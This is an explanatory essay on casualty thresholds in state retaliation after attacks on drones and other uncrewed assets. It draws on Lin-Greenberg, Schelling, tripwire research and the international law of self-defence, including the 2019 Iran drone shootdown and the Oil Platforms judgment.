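# Casualty thresholds in retaliation after attacks on drones, data centres and other technical assets

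## What a casualty threshold is

In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory airstrike, by his own account ten minutes before it was due. DW reported that a general had told him the strike might kill 150 people, and that Trump judged this disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Price does not explain the decision. The drone cost about 130 million dollars, more than seven times as much as an MC-12, a small reconnaissance plane with a crew of four, according to figures in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022). Unlike the MC-12, the drone was flown remotely, with no one on board. A casualty threshold is the number of deaths on a state's own side below which it tends not to answer an attack with military force. The idea matters more as armies and economies come to depend on things that an enemy can destroy without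 killing anyone, such as drones, radar stations and data centres.

The idea of a threshold comes from the study of escalation, which is an increase in the intensity or geographic scope of a conflict. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, takes from the earlier escalation scholar Richard Smoke the idea of a "saliency criterion", a line between attacks that warrant an escalatory reprisal and attacks that do not. A state could base that line on deaths, the weapon used or the kind of target, so it may well retaliate after an attack that killed no one.

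"Casualty" is also a wider word than "death", but a casualty threshold refers to deaths. The Department of Defense's *DoD Personnel Casualty Matters, Policies, and Procedures* (2008), which sets the American military's rules for recording losses and telling families, defines a casualty as anyone dead, missing, ill or injured, so a soldier with a broken arm is a casualty. Officials and reporters are not always careful about the difference. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Iraqi leaders a warning that he knew they would relay to Tehran. Gulf News' *Pompeo warns Iran about trigger for US military action* describes the trigger for an American counterattack as the death of a single service member in one place and as a single American casualty in another.

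### Own deaths and expected enemy deaths

Accounts of restraint often confuse two numbers. Own deaths are the people killed by the original attack on the side now deciding whether to retaliate. Expected enemy deaths are the people the planned reprisal would kill on the other side, according to the forecast given to the decision-maker. Vice President Mike Pence referred to both in June 2019, when he told CBS that a possible 150 deaths in an American airstrike were not a proportional response to the downing of an unmanned vehicle. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) includes the remark in a collection of statements.

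A state's own deaths and the enemy deaths it expects to cause can favour different decisions. Suppose a state loses a drone and can reply by bombing an unstaffed radar at night. If the decision depends on its own deaths, the state should hold back, because it has lost no one. If it depends on expected enemy deaths, the state has little reason not to strike, because that number is close to zero. Now suppose a state loses a crew of four and the only worthwhile target is in a crowded town. Its own losses favour a strike, but the number of people it expects to kill weighs against one.

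In June 2019, Iran's shootdown of a US drone killed no one, and a general estimated that the retaliatory strike would kill 150 people. Both counts were reasons for restraint, so this episode alone cannot show which one mattered. Trump cited each at different times. On the day of the shootdown he said that a man or woman aboard "would have made a big, big difference", and the next morning he gave the general's estimate as his reason for calling off the strike. An appeal to proportion needs both counts because it compares the harm suffered with the harm about to be done.

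### Attacks that kill no one

A state may suffer no deaths in an attack because no one was present, as is always the case aboard a drone. People may also have been present and survived. Or they may have left because the attacker warned them, for example by telephoning the night shift at a power station an hour before the missile arrived.

*US launches new strikes on Iran after helicopter downed* (Stewart, Gebeily and Ramadan, 2026) reports that an American Apache helicopter went down near the coast of Oman in June 2026, and that a US official blamed an Iranian attack drone. An uncrewed Navy boat rescued both crew members, two hours after the crash according to the military. Trump said that the pilot was fine and that the incident "wasn't a big deal", but the United States bombed Iran the same day.

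A government that counts only deaths treats a downed drone, a downed helicopter whose crew is rescued, and an attack on an evacuated building alike, even though the attackers may have differed in their willingness to kill. Someone who knowingly fires at a helicopter accepts that the crew may well die, and it is mostly luck if they survive. An attacker who telephones a warning first has tried to avoid killing, and the victim knows it. A government that cares about intentions, or about what the attacker will try next time, has good reason to treat the helicopter attack more like a lethal one.

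Injured people count as survivors, so an attack that wounds fifty of a state's own people and kills none stays below a threshold set in deaths. Such an attack is still much worse than the loss of a machine, so a state that retaliates after it has not shown that it would retaliate for the loss of a machine.

Prisoners and missing people are harder to classify. A captured pilot is alive, but Lin-Greenberg groups prisoners with the dead because a government cannot quietly disown a person held by its rival as it can a lost drone. When people are missing, the Department of Defense asks commanders for a preliminary assessment within ten days where practicable, so a president may have to choose a reprisal before anyone knows whether any of the country's own people have died.

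### Necessary, sufficient, or only more likely

The claim that retaliation depends on deaths has three versions of very different strength. In what follows, F is a military response, D is the number of deaths on the attacked side, and P(F | D) is the probability of F given D.

- Deaths are necessary: without own deaths there is no military response, so P(F | D = 0) = 0.
- Deaths are sufficient: any own death brings a military response, so P(F | D ≥ 1) = 1.
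- Deaths make a response more likely: P(F | D ≥ 1) > P(F | D = 0), other things being equal.

An analysis published by The World, an American nonprofit newsroom, comes close to the claim of necessity. It argues that the 2019 shootdown did not open a wider war because the aircraft was a drone, and that going to war to avenge a person is quite different from going to war to avenge equipment. As a general rule, necessity would be refuted by a single military reprisal after an attack that killed no one, and the Apache strikes appear to be such a reprisal. A defender could narrow the rule to "no military response unless people were aboard", which the Apache case does not contradict. A defender could also reply that the helicopter may not have been the whole cause of the strikes. Brennan (2026), in *Iran live updates*, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle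 East, called them a response to attacks on commercial ships as well.

Pompeo's warning is the purest form of the claim of sufficiency, with the threshold at one death. Later events in 2019 fitted the warning. After months without retaliating against Iran, Trump ordered airstrikes on an Iranian-backed militia in Iraq. Agence France-Presse's *Trump sets 'red line' for Tehran amid mounting risks* (2019) read the order as a message that killing Americans was the line. The strikes followed the death of a civilian contractor in a rocket attack at Kirkuk, according to the Inquirer's printing of the same story. Pompeo had spoken of service members, so in practice the line covered more people than his warning had.

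One case that fits does not establish a rule, and a threat is weak evidence of what a state will do, because a government gains if its rival believes that one death will trigger retaliation, whether or not it would. But experts told the news agency that Iran might take the announcement of the threshold as a sign that provocations short of killing were tolerable.

Lin-Greenberg defends the more modest claim that deaths raise the odds of retaliation. He argues that states retaliate less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, and calls this "remote-controlled restraint". New Books Network's *Erik Lin-Greenberg, "The Remote Revolution"*, a page on his 2025 book, describes leaders as "less likely" to escalate after attacks on drones. The claim allows for exceptions, and Lin-Greenberg himself notes that repeated attacks on drones could bring a harsher response once the losses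 cut into a state's ability to operate, which would happen sooner for a state with a small fleet. Because the claim allows for exceptions, no single case can refute it, and testing it takes many comparable attacks, some lethal and some not.

The claim is also only about what follows an attack, so there could be many more attacks even if leaders show restraint after each one. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg said that drones widen the range of situations in which leaders will use force, even though the confrontations do not necessarily escalate.

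The threshold can be higher than one death. A state might not respond to two deaths but bomb after twenty. If each extra death only makes retaliation slightly more likely, the term "threshold" applies only loosely, because there is no point at which the likelihood jumps.

### A scale of responses

"Retaliation" covers everything from an angry letter to a bombing campaign, so comparing cases requires a scale.

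| Response | What the state does |
|---|---|
| None | Takes no visible action |
| Protest | Condemns the attack, sends a formal diplomatic note or complains to the United Nations |
| Sanctions | Imposes trade, financial or travel penalties |
| Covert or cyber action | Carries out sabotage it does not acknowledge, or attacks computer systems |
| Show of force | Moves or alerts forces so that the rival notices, without firing |
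| Limited strike | Attacks a small set of targets over a short time |
| Wider strikes | Attacks more targets, for longer or over more territory |

This order is based on Lin-Greenberg's, in which a diplomatic rebuke is less escalatory than a show of force, and a show of force less escalatory than a strike. The two kinds of strike are kinetic responses, meaning retaliation by physical force. A casualty threshold is a claim about when states resort to them. States often respond in several ways at once, and the most forceful response then determines the level. After the 2019 shootdown, the United States added sanctions and carried out a cyber attack, so its response counts as covert or cyber action. The Apache reprisal was a limited strike on air defences, ground control stations and radar sites near the Strait of Hormuz.

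The ranking is based on the open use of armed force rather than the damage done, so a cyber attack that wrecks a power grid ranks below a flight of bombers that drops nothing. The scale also doesn't account for expected enemy deaths, so a raid on an empty radar site and a raid that kills 150 people can both be limited strikes.

The standard political science dataset for this kind of question is the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers threats, displays and uses of military force between states from 1816 to 2014. It includes force against another state's property, so the destruction of an unoccupied machine can count as a dispute even if nobody dies. Its categories are coarse for studying the casualty threshold, because they exclude sanctions and class both a single raid and a longer round of bombing short of war as uses of force. Coverage also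 ends before the 2019 and 2026 incidents.

### What the evidence can show

Decisions to retaliate are rare, and governments keep much of the record secret. Each kind of evidence gets around part of that difficulty.

Case histories involve real leaders facing real stakes, but nobody can test whether Trump would have decided differently in June 2019 if the drone had carried a crew. Basic facts may also be in dispute. A senior official said that American planes were in the air when the order to stop came, but Trump told NBC that they were not. Shear, Cooper and Schmitt, in *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was ‘Not Proportionate’*, questioned the timing of the death estimate, which is a reason not to treat a president's account of his own motives as complete. Secrecy also biases the sample. If governments hide some drone losses and do nothing about them, the known cases make retaliation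 for drones look more common than it is. Covert reprisals have the opposite effect, because outsiders record them as no response.

Experiments can change one fact and hold the rest constant, which is not possible with historical cases. Lin-Greenberg gave teams of people with military experience half an hour to plan a response to the same shootdown in a fictional crisis, except that some teams lost a drone and others lost a crewed plane. Observers take notes on the teams' discussions in such games, which provides evidence of their reasoning as well as their choices. But there were only seven games and 28 players, nobody faced real consequences, and the players stood in for military planners, who usually advise on such decisions rather than make them. Survey experiments reach more people and allow statistical tests, but they reduce the decision to a menu of answers. The games also cannot show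 how teams would have responded if the plane's crew had survived, because all four people on board died in the scenario.

Legal rules on when a state may use force, and how it must justify doing so, are separate from casualty thresholds. Article 51 of the UN Charter, for example, preserves a right of self-defence after an "armed attack". These rules influence what governments say in public, and perhaps what their lawyers let them do, but official language is a poor guide to where a threshold lies. In 2019 Trump called off a strike because it was not "proportionate". In 2026 Central Command described its strikes after the Apache incident as "self-defense" and "proportional", although both of the helicopter's crew were alive.

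## Why deaths might change the decision

Lin-Greenberg distinguishes instrumental reasons for retaliating, such as preventing the next attack or protecting a state's standing, from emotional ones, such as avenging a wrong. Deaths among a state's own people could strengthen both. Deaths also make an attack harder to hide. These explanations imply reprisals of different sizes, and some of them depend on people being aboard, whether or not anyone dies.

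### Answering in kind

Economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) is the classic account of measured retaliation. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts from the book. Schelling observed that governments tend to reply "in the same currency". If Moscow restricts the travel of American diplomats, Washington first thinks of restricting Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fisheries. A punishment that resembles the offence is easier for the offender to understand. Schelling compared the practice to a farm custom of tying a dead chicken around the neck of the dog that killed it.

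The resemblance matters because rivals in a crisis have little chance to explain themselves and bargain mostly through what they do. The size and form of a reprisal must therefore show which act prompted it. Schelling's main example was the American air raid on North Vietnam in August 1964, after a reported attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. President Lyndon Johnson called the response "limited and fitting". *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002) quotes Schelling's description of the raid as "an expressive bit of repartee".

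A state that matches its response to the harm it suffered will do more after losing a crew than after losing a drone. It also has a reason not to go further, since an excessive reprisal may provoke a larger one. Lin-Greenberg adds that leaders may consider some losses too small to need a forceful response.

Taken strictly, though, answering the loss of a drone in kind means destroying something comparable, such as an enemy drone or an empty missile launcher. A government that follows this rule but does not strike must either think the loss trivial or lack a target it can hit without killing people.

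Schelling also separated the wish to punish from military need. He thought China had entered the Korean War mainly to stop the American army from conquering all of Korea, not in reply to any particular incident. Such a need can arise without any deaths. A state that loses the only radar covering its coast may have to destroy the missile battery that hit it, even if the radar was unmanned.

### Lines that both sides can see

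Schelling's work also helps to explain why Smoke's saliency criterion might be based on deaths. Rivals who cannot negotiate openly need limits that both will recognise without discussion, and all-or-nothing limits are the easiest to recognise. In the Second World War, he argued, "no gas" was a simple rule, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. Zero deaths is a similarly simple limit, because everyone can distinguish no deaths from one, while rivals would struggle to agree on how many millions of dollars of damage counts as serious.

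Like deaths, the kind of target attacked can be a conspicuous threshold for stronger retaliation. Syrian artillery had often shelled Israeli military outposts, and Israel had replied with ground fire. When the Syrians fired on civilians in late 1964, Israel used aircraft instead. Schelling had heard that the Israelis thought a serious departure from routine deserved a departure in return. A government could similarly treat any attack on a crewed aircraft as crossing a threshold, whatever happened to the crew. Military officers whom Lin-Greenberg surveyed favoured stronger responses to attacks on crewed aircraft than to attacks on drones, even when the pilot was rescued.

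Schelling regarded nearly all such thresholds as matters of belief and expectation, so states can change them by how they act. He wrote that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons in later conflicts, there would have been a strong case for using them in Korea, before a habit of restraint formed. The same reasoning applies to drones, though the stakes are much lower. Each time a state ignores the loss of a drone, it strengthens the expectation that others can attack its drones without retaliation. A state that wants to protect its drones therefore has a reason to respond to the first loss.

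### Reputation and public pressure

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, argued that a country's threats depend on one another. He wrote that Washington had to react in one place so that Moscow would believe it would react in another. On this view, a state that leaves an attack unanswered loses credibility as well as whatever the attack destroyed.

According to Lin-Greenberg, officials fear that letting an attack go unpunished will weaken their position in the next crisis, and elected leaders also fear that voters will think them weak or incompetent. He expects both fears to grow with how serious the loss seems, and people care more about a dead crew than about a wrecked machine.

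Some survey evidence links deaths to public disapproval. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, describe an experiment by political scientist Michael Tomz in which an American president threatened to drive out an invader and then did nothing. Participants disapproved more strongly when they read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. But Reiter and Poast also cite surveys in which presidential rhetoric greatly reduced the penalty for backing down. Some voters dislike force so much that they would punish a leader just for threatening it. A leader who wants to stay out of a fight therefore has some room to do so.

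Concern for reputation can also favour a response when nobody has died. A rival that has destroyed three drones without consequence may well conclude that it can destroy a fourth. Teams that lost a drone in Lin-Greenberg's wargames raised this concern but chose responses short of a strike. Reputation therefore does not explain why a government would bomb after a deadly attack but protest after the loss of a drone, unless deaths make a mild response look much worse.

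### Anger and revenge

Lin-Greenberg draws on the political scientists Löwenheim and Heimann, and on Liberman, for the emotional side of his theory. An attack that causes moral outrage or humiliation makes people angrier, and anger makes them want to make the offender suffer. Losing a machine is less of an affront than losing a person, so it should cause less anger.

Revenge differs from answering in kind, in which a government tries to match the harm and then stop. On Löwenheim and Heimann's account, angry leaders care less about how a reprisal will hurt them, and Lin-Greenberg cites experiments in which anger made people more willing to take risks. Deaths might therefore lead a government to launch a larger strike than it would have thought sensible before the attack. Reiter and Poast mention a survey about a hypothetical Iranian attack that killed American troops, in which the desire for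 revenge was a key reason why participants would support a nuclear attack on Iranian civilians.

This anger does not force a leader to act. Reiter and Poast quote Rachel Stein, who studied revenge and support for war, describing public approval of revenge as "a latent source of support for war" that leaders can activate through what they say. A president can name the dead in a televised speech or barely mention them. It is also hard to tell anger from calculation. An official who wants a strike to "send a message" may be trying to prevent future attacks, acting out of fury, or both.

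### Losses that a government can hide

Lin-Greenberg draws on Austin Carson, a scholar of secret warfare, who argues that governments can limit escalation by keeping hostile acts out of public view. If the public never learns of an attack, it cannot demand a reprisal. This matters for drones because a government can easily disown one it has lost.

The Cold War offers some support. In his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) reports that the United States generally refused to acknowledge losing drones to communist states, even after those states had paraded the wreckage through their capitals. It often escalated after losing crewed aircraft, though usually only with a strongly worded diplomatic message.

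In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and the dispute led to the cancellation of a summit between the two countries' leaders. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that if the plane had been a drone, the summit would very likely have gone ahead, because Moscow would have been embarrassed to admit the intrusion and Washington would have ignored the loss. This is a plausible guess, but Powers survived, so his capture, rather than a death, made the incident hard to conceal.

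A government can hide a loss more easily if the attacker also stays quiet. But Lin-Greenberg's theory does not depend on secrecy, since he argues that a government can publicly acknowledge losing a drone and still hold back.

### Remote-controlled restraint

Lin-Greenberg uses these ideas to make three predictions about how officials in a crisis between states would react to losing a drone, compared with losing a crewed aircraft. They would talk less about weakening the rival's forces or protecting their country's reputation. They would also talk less about punishment and revenge, and be less willing to take risks. Third, they would choose a milder response. The predictions about what officials discuss are useful because teams could choose the same response for different reasons.

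*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) also argues that a drone attack is less of an affront to the honour of the state it hits. That claim is separate from a casualty threshold, which depends on the victim's losses rather than the attacker's equipment, because a drone can still kill many people on the ground.

Restraint after a drone loss might reflect low stakes rather than the absence of a crew, if governments send drones on unimportant missions and crewed aircraft on important ones. Lin-Greenberg replies to this objection that China flies drones over contested areas of the East and South China Seas, and that the United States has sent them to the Baltic states. He adds that a government cannot be sure of keeping a mission low-risk, because its rival may choose to escalate. These examples show that some drone missions are important, but not that they are as important on average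 as crewed ones, so a simple comparison of past shootdowns could still exaggerate the effect of having no crew.

Lin-Greenberg's exception for repeated losses follows from the instrumental part of the theory. Each lost drone can add to the military need to stop the attacks, even if no single loss makes anyone angry.

### Tripwires

If deaths make retaliation more likely, a government can make its threats more believable by stationing people where an attack would kill them. These people are called a tripwire. Schelling's example was West Berlin, a Western enclave surrounded by communist East Germany, where he counted 7,000 American troops in an Allied garrison of 12,000. The troops could not have stopped the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and he thought their deaths would guarantee a wider response.

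A state that has promised to fight for an ally may decide against it when the moment comes, and its enemy knows this. The argument is that once the enemy has killed the state's soldiers, backing out would damage the state's honour and reputation so much that it has little choice but to fight. The enemy must therefore decide whether to start a fight that neither side wants. Schelling believed that deterrence usually fails because someone sees a "loophole" that the defender has not closed. A machine with nobody nearby can be such a loophole, since its owner can lose it and still choose not to fight.

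Reiter and Poast doubt that deaths compel a government to act. In October 1941, before the United States had entered the Second World War, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. Deaths can make people either more or less willing to fight. After American peacekeepers were killed in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew its forces.

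Reiter and Poast also argue that even an attacker that expects intervention may go ahead if it hopes to seize its objective before help arrives. In March 1949, North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin refused, partly because as many as 20,000 American troops were there. By that autumn, North Korea estimated the number at between 500 and 2,400. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950 and insisted that it be quick.

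The small American force in Korea failed to deter the attack, but the United States still went to war over the attack. Korea is therefore better evidence about what attackers fear than about whether deaths change a defender's decision. Berlin is weaker evidence for tripwires than Schelling believed. Reiter and Poast report that archives opened since he wrote show no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison may have had no attack to deter.

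In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, Musgrave and Ward (2021) asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on troops stationed abroad. The attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than a concern for reputation. The small effect weakens the idea that an outraged public will force a president to act. It is still compatible with the claim that deaths raise the odds of retaliation, because support did rise and leaders may have their own reasons to retaliate.

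Slack argues in a University of Chicago dissertation that tripwires do deter conventional war when larger forces stand ready to follow, but accepts that determined attackers will turn to other methods, some of them violent, that do not trigger the tripwire.

### Moral hazard

Attackers who expect no punishment for destroying machines may be more tempted to do it. This is a form of moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people who are covered against a loss may take less care to avoid it. It is the main drawback of restraint, because a government that avoids escalation after one attack may encourage another.

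Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, reports a talk in which Lin-Greenberg uses the term for a different temptation, the drone owner's greater readiness to use force. The two temptations can reinforce each other, with one state sending more drones and its rival shooting more of them down.

Lin-Greenberg accepts that leaders may be more willing to shoot down drones if they expect no retaliation. In a review of his 2025 book, Alnajar reports that surveyed officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-designed drone than an equally threatening crewed jet. Alnajar mainly objects that Lin-Greenberg never weighs the greater frequency of drone incidents against their lower risk of escalation to judge the effect on total violence. If drones halved the chance that an incident would escalate but tripled the number of incidents, more incidents would escalate.

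A government could try to remove the temptation by threatening to retaliate for attacks on machines as well. Such a threat is hard to make believable, because the attacker knows that the victim will have lost only equipment and may have to kill people to retaliate.

### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how these considerations fit together. The numbers are invented, and all the quantities are in the same arbitrary units. Suppose that a state strikes when

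2D + V + R > C

where D is the number of own deaths, V is the value of what the state lost, R is the reputational cost of inaction, and C is the cost of the reprisal. C includes the expected enemy deaths and the risk of a wider war.

The state loses an aircraft worth 3, and it would lose 2 in reputation if it did nothing. It can choose between a strike expected to kill 150 people, which would lower its payoff by 12, and a strike on an empty radar site, which would lower its payoff by 4.

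| What the state lost | 2D + V + R | Strike expected to kill 150 (C = 12) | Strike on an empty radar site (C = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | Not justified | Justified |
| A crewed aircraft, with four dead | 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 | Justified | Justified |

Deaths in the initial attack change the decision only for the strike expected to kill 150. Rearranging the inequality shows that a strike is worthwhile only if D is greater than (C − V − R) / 2. For that strike, the figure is 3.5, so the casualty threshold is four deaths. For the empty radar site, it is below zero, so the strike is worthwhile even if no one has died. The same government can therefore have different thresholds for different targets without changing its values. A rival could exploit this by placing its missile launchers in crowded towns, which would raise C and let it destroy more before a strike became worthwhile.

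The mechanisms above change different parts of the sum. If the government can hide the loss of the drone, R might fall to zero. The total would then be 3, too little to justify even the strike on the empty radar site. Anger could make leaders discount the cost of a reprisal. After two deaths the total is 9, less than the full cost of 12, but leaders angry enough to count only two-thirds of that cost would compare 9 with 8 and strike.

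Repeated losses increase V if the state adds them up over a crisis. If each drone is worth 3 and R stays at 2, three losses give a total of 11 and four give 14, so the fourth loss justifies the strike expected to kill 150. A state with a small fleet might value each drone at 6 and reach 14 after two losses.

The inequality leaves out some things governments may care about. It gives the same total for attacks on a drone and on a crewed aircraft of equal value if the crew survives, even though whoever attacked the aircraft was willing to kill. It also gives every death the same weight, but Schelling's reasoning about conspicuous lines suggests that the first death matters most. Adding a fixed amount once anyone dies would account for this.

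## Whether international law requires deaths before force may be used

International law sets no minimum number of deaths for self-defence. A state may use force after an attack that only destroyed property if the attack was serious enough. Losing a few soldiers does not automatically give it that right. But judges and lawyers treat deaths as one sign of how serious an attack was, so a state that has lost only a machine may have a weaker legal case for striking back.

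### Force and armed attack

The two articles of the UN Charter that set out the basic rules on force do not mention deaths. Article 2(4) requires members to refrain from the "threat or use of force" against other states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations".

The two articles use different terms, and most of the legal argument about destroyed machines depends on that difference. If "armed attack" is narrower than "use of force", some attacks are illegal but do not entitle the victim to respond with force.

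The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, took this view in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. It held the United States responsible for laying mines in Nicaraguan waters and for attacks on ports and oil installations. The United States claimed to be acting in collective self-defence, which means helping another state that has suffered an armed attack. It argued that Nicaragua had attacked its neighbours, including El Salvador, where rebels were receiving weapons from Nicaragua.

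The Court classed the mining and the raids on oil installations as uses of force, so an attack on property can violate the ban on force. But it reserved the term "armed attack" for the "most grave forms" of force, which differ from a "mere frontier incident" in their "scale and effects". It held that supplying weapons to the Salvadoran rebels was not an armed attack.

The judges gave no figure for either scale or effects. Deaths are an obvious effect of an attack, and so is physical destruction, such as a burnt-out refinery. Deaths are also not always enough. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal that ruled on the war between those countries, held in its *Partial Award, Jus Ad Bellum* (2005) that local clashes between small infantry units were not an armed attack, even though people had died. The legal scholar Christine Gray called the decision "troubling" and criticised its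 brevity on such a disputed question (Gray 2006), so it is a weak basis for a general rule.

### Damage without deaths

The Court came closer to addressing this question in a case that Iran brought over American attacks on its oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States said it launched the first attack in response to a missile strike that injured six crew members on the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The second attack came after an American warship, the USS Samuel B. Roberts, hit a mine, which injured ten sailors and killed none.

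In its Oil Platforms judgment, the International Court of Justice (2003) rejected the American claim of self-defence because the evidence did not prove that Iran had fired the missile or laid the mine, not because nobody had died. The Court also doubted that whoever was responsible for the missile and several earlier incidents had been aiming at the United States in particular. It did not rule out that "the mining of a single military vessel might be sufficient" to justify self-defence.

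That remark leaves open the use of force after an attack that kills no one, but it is cautious and did not decide the case. It also concerned a crewed warship with ten wounded, so it does not settle what a state may do after losing an unmanned machine. Bekker (2003), in *The World Court Finds that U.S. Attacks on Iranian Oil Platforms*, reports that the Court ruled by 14 votes to two and found no breach of the commercial treaty under which Iran had sued. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a scholarly critique, concludes that the judges dealt with self-defence inadequately.

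*The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) is a more recent, non-binding restatement drawn up by an international group of lawyers. It treats damage to property almost the same as harm to people. It defines an armed attack as a deliberate use of force that normally includes one of several things, such as an invasion or force "causing, or liable to cause, human casualties or significant physical damage". "Significant" excludes only token or trifling damage.

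The words "liable to cause" cover a missile that the target's defences intercept or that misses and falls into the sea. By the same logic, an attack on a helicopter can qualify as an armed attack even if the crew survives. Smaller uses of force can also add up to an armed attack if they form a pattern of continuing armed activity, which could help a state that keeps losing drones justify using force in response.

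Several governments have taken similar positions on cyber attacks. According to Graham, Finland refers to "death, injury or substantial material damage", and Poland includes the destruction of property of significant value. States disagree about attacks that disable vital infrastructure without physically damaging it. Singapore thinks that a long outage of critical infrastructure could sometimes be enough.

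These approaches give different answers about the drone that Iran shot down in June 2019. The aircraft was expensive, so its destruction was not a trivial loss. But Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, thought it "highly doubtful" that destroying one unmanned aircraft was an armed attack. In Just Security's *Top Expert Backgrounder on Aborted U.S. Strike and Cyber Operation Against Iran*, he judged it much less serious than the mining of a warship because it had put no lives at risk. He added that the absence of deaths made it easier to call the shootdown a frontier incident.

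### The American position

The United States rejects the distinction between a "use of force" and an "armed attack". The Defense Department's Law of War Manual states that the right of self-defence "potentially applies against any illegal use of force". Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual* traces the wording to a 2012 speech by Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser. On this view, shooting down a drone in international airspace is an armed attack, regardless of the drone's cost and even though no one is aboard.

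The main argument for the American view is practical. Zweifach (2013) points out in *Plugging the Gap* that a state may suffer repeated low-level violence and have no lawful military means of protecting itself. A rival that understood the rule could keep each attack just below the threshold.

The UN Charter prohibits the "use of force" but permits self-defence against an "armed attack", and this difference in wording is an obstacle to treating the two as the same. Beer describes the narrower reading of "armed attack" as the common one. Under that reading, an unlawful use of force does not automatically entitle the victim to respond militarily. France, Germany and Finland all distinguish between the two terms. Schmitt thought Japan might be moving towards the American position but wrote that that position was "not widely accepted to say the least". Conflicts could also escalate if every exchange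 of fire at a border gave one side a legal ground for airstrikes.

For the United States, then, the lack of deaths in June 2019 did not by itself legally bar a strike. If American officials had legal doubts, those doubts were more likely about the drone's disputed location and the other conditions of self-defence. Schmitt thought the United States would have had no right of self-defence if the drone had been in Iranian airspace, as Iran maintained.

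### Necessity before proportionality

Even after an armed attack, a state may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if the attack is continuing or more attacks are coming, and peaceful means offer no reasonable prospect of stopping them. A state may not use force merely to punish.

In *The Aborted Iran Strike*, Corn (2019), a former US Army lawyer, argued that the public debate over the cancelled strike had overlooked this condition. The shootdown was over before the United States could strike back. A strike could still have been lawful if Iran's missile was the first attack in a longer campaign, but not if the aim was revenge. Corn acknowledged that outsiders can rarely check a claim that more attacks were coming, because the intelligence behind it is secret, and thought that governments owed the public a fuller explanation when a strike looked like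 retaliation.

Schmitt found little public evidence that Iran was planning further attacks on American forces. He concluded that, without reliable intelligence to the contrary, the planned strike looked like retaliation, as officials and commentators had described it. The International Court of Justice had applied the same condition, necessity, in the Nicaragua case. It found that American measures were not necessary because they began months after El Salvador's government had repelled the main rebel offensive.

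This condition does not depend on how many people the original attack killed. Even a state that has lost fifty soldiers has a weak claim to self-defence if the attacker has clearly stopped. The claim is stronger when a state has lost only an unstaffed radar but the attacker is about to destroy five more, provided the loss of the radar counts as an armed attack.

### What proportionality means in law

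Trump tweeted that the expected deaths were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone" (reproduced in Truthdig's *Iran Had Every Right to Shoot Down That Drone*). He was using "proportionate" in its everyday sense, to mean that a response roughly matches the harm done. Schmitt replied in Just Security that this "is not the law."

On his account, the legal limit is the force required to end the attack and restore the victim's security, which may be more or less than the attacker used. Suppose a state loses an unmanned radar and learns that four missile batteries are about to fire on other radars. Bombing the batteries might kill thirty soldiers and still be proportionate because it would stop the attacks, whereas bombing an unrelated barracks would be hard to justify even if it killed only one.

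A separate rule, also called proportionality, applies to each strike once fighting has begun. It forbids an attack that is likely to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Expected enemy deaths therefore matter under this rule only if the dead would be civilians. Trump did not say who the 150 were. Schmitt found it very difficult to believe that commanders would have recommended killing 150 civilians over a drone.

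When the International Court of Justice judged whether American attacks on Iranian oil platforms were proportionate, it compared the size of the response with the harm suffered, including whether anyone had died. In April 1988 the United States attacked platforms as part of a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The Court held that this was disproportionate to the mining of one warship, which was "severely damaged but not sunk, and without loss of life". The judges thought that a smaller attack in October 1987, before which American forces had warned the Iranians on the platforms to leave, might have been proportionate had it met the other conditions for self-defence.

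Trump's use of the word misstated the rule, but the idea behind it has some basis in law. A government that responds on a large scale to an attack that killed no one runs a legal risk, even if it can give a defensive reason for each target.

### The cyber operation

Schmitt thought the American cyber operation, which reportedly targeted the computer systems that control Iranian missiles and rockets, was easier to justify than the airstrike. If the operation did not amount to a use of force, it could be a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach of the law. A state does not have to suffer an armed attack before taking a countermeasure, so a state that has lost a machine can take one even if it cannot show that the loss was grave enough for self-defence. The airstrike was also harder to justify because this milder option was available.

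It is difficult to decide when a cyber operation becomes a use of force. Just Security's *Reassessing U.S. Cyber Operations Against Iran and the Use of Force* lists factors such as the severity, directness and immediacy of the effects. France gives the example of penetrating military systems to weaken a country's defences, which comes close to what the United States reportedly did. On the French view, the cyber operation might have needed the same legal justification as the airstrike it replaced. Whether it was a use of force remains unclear because its full effects are not public.

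### When the target belongs to a foreign company

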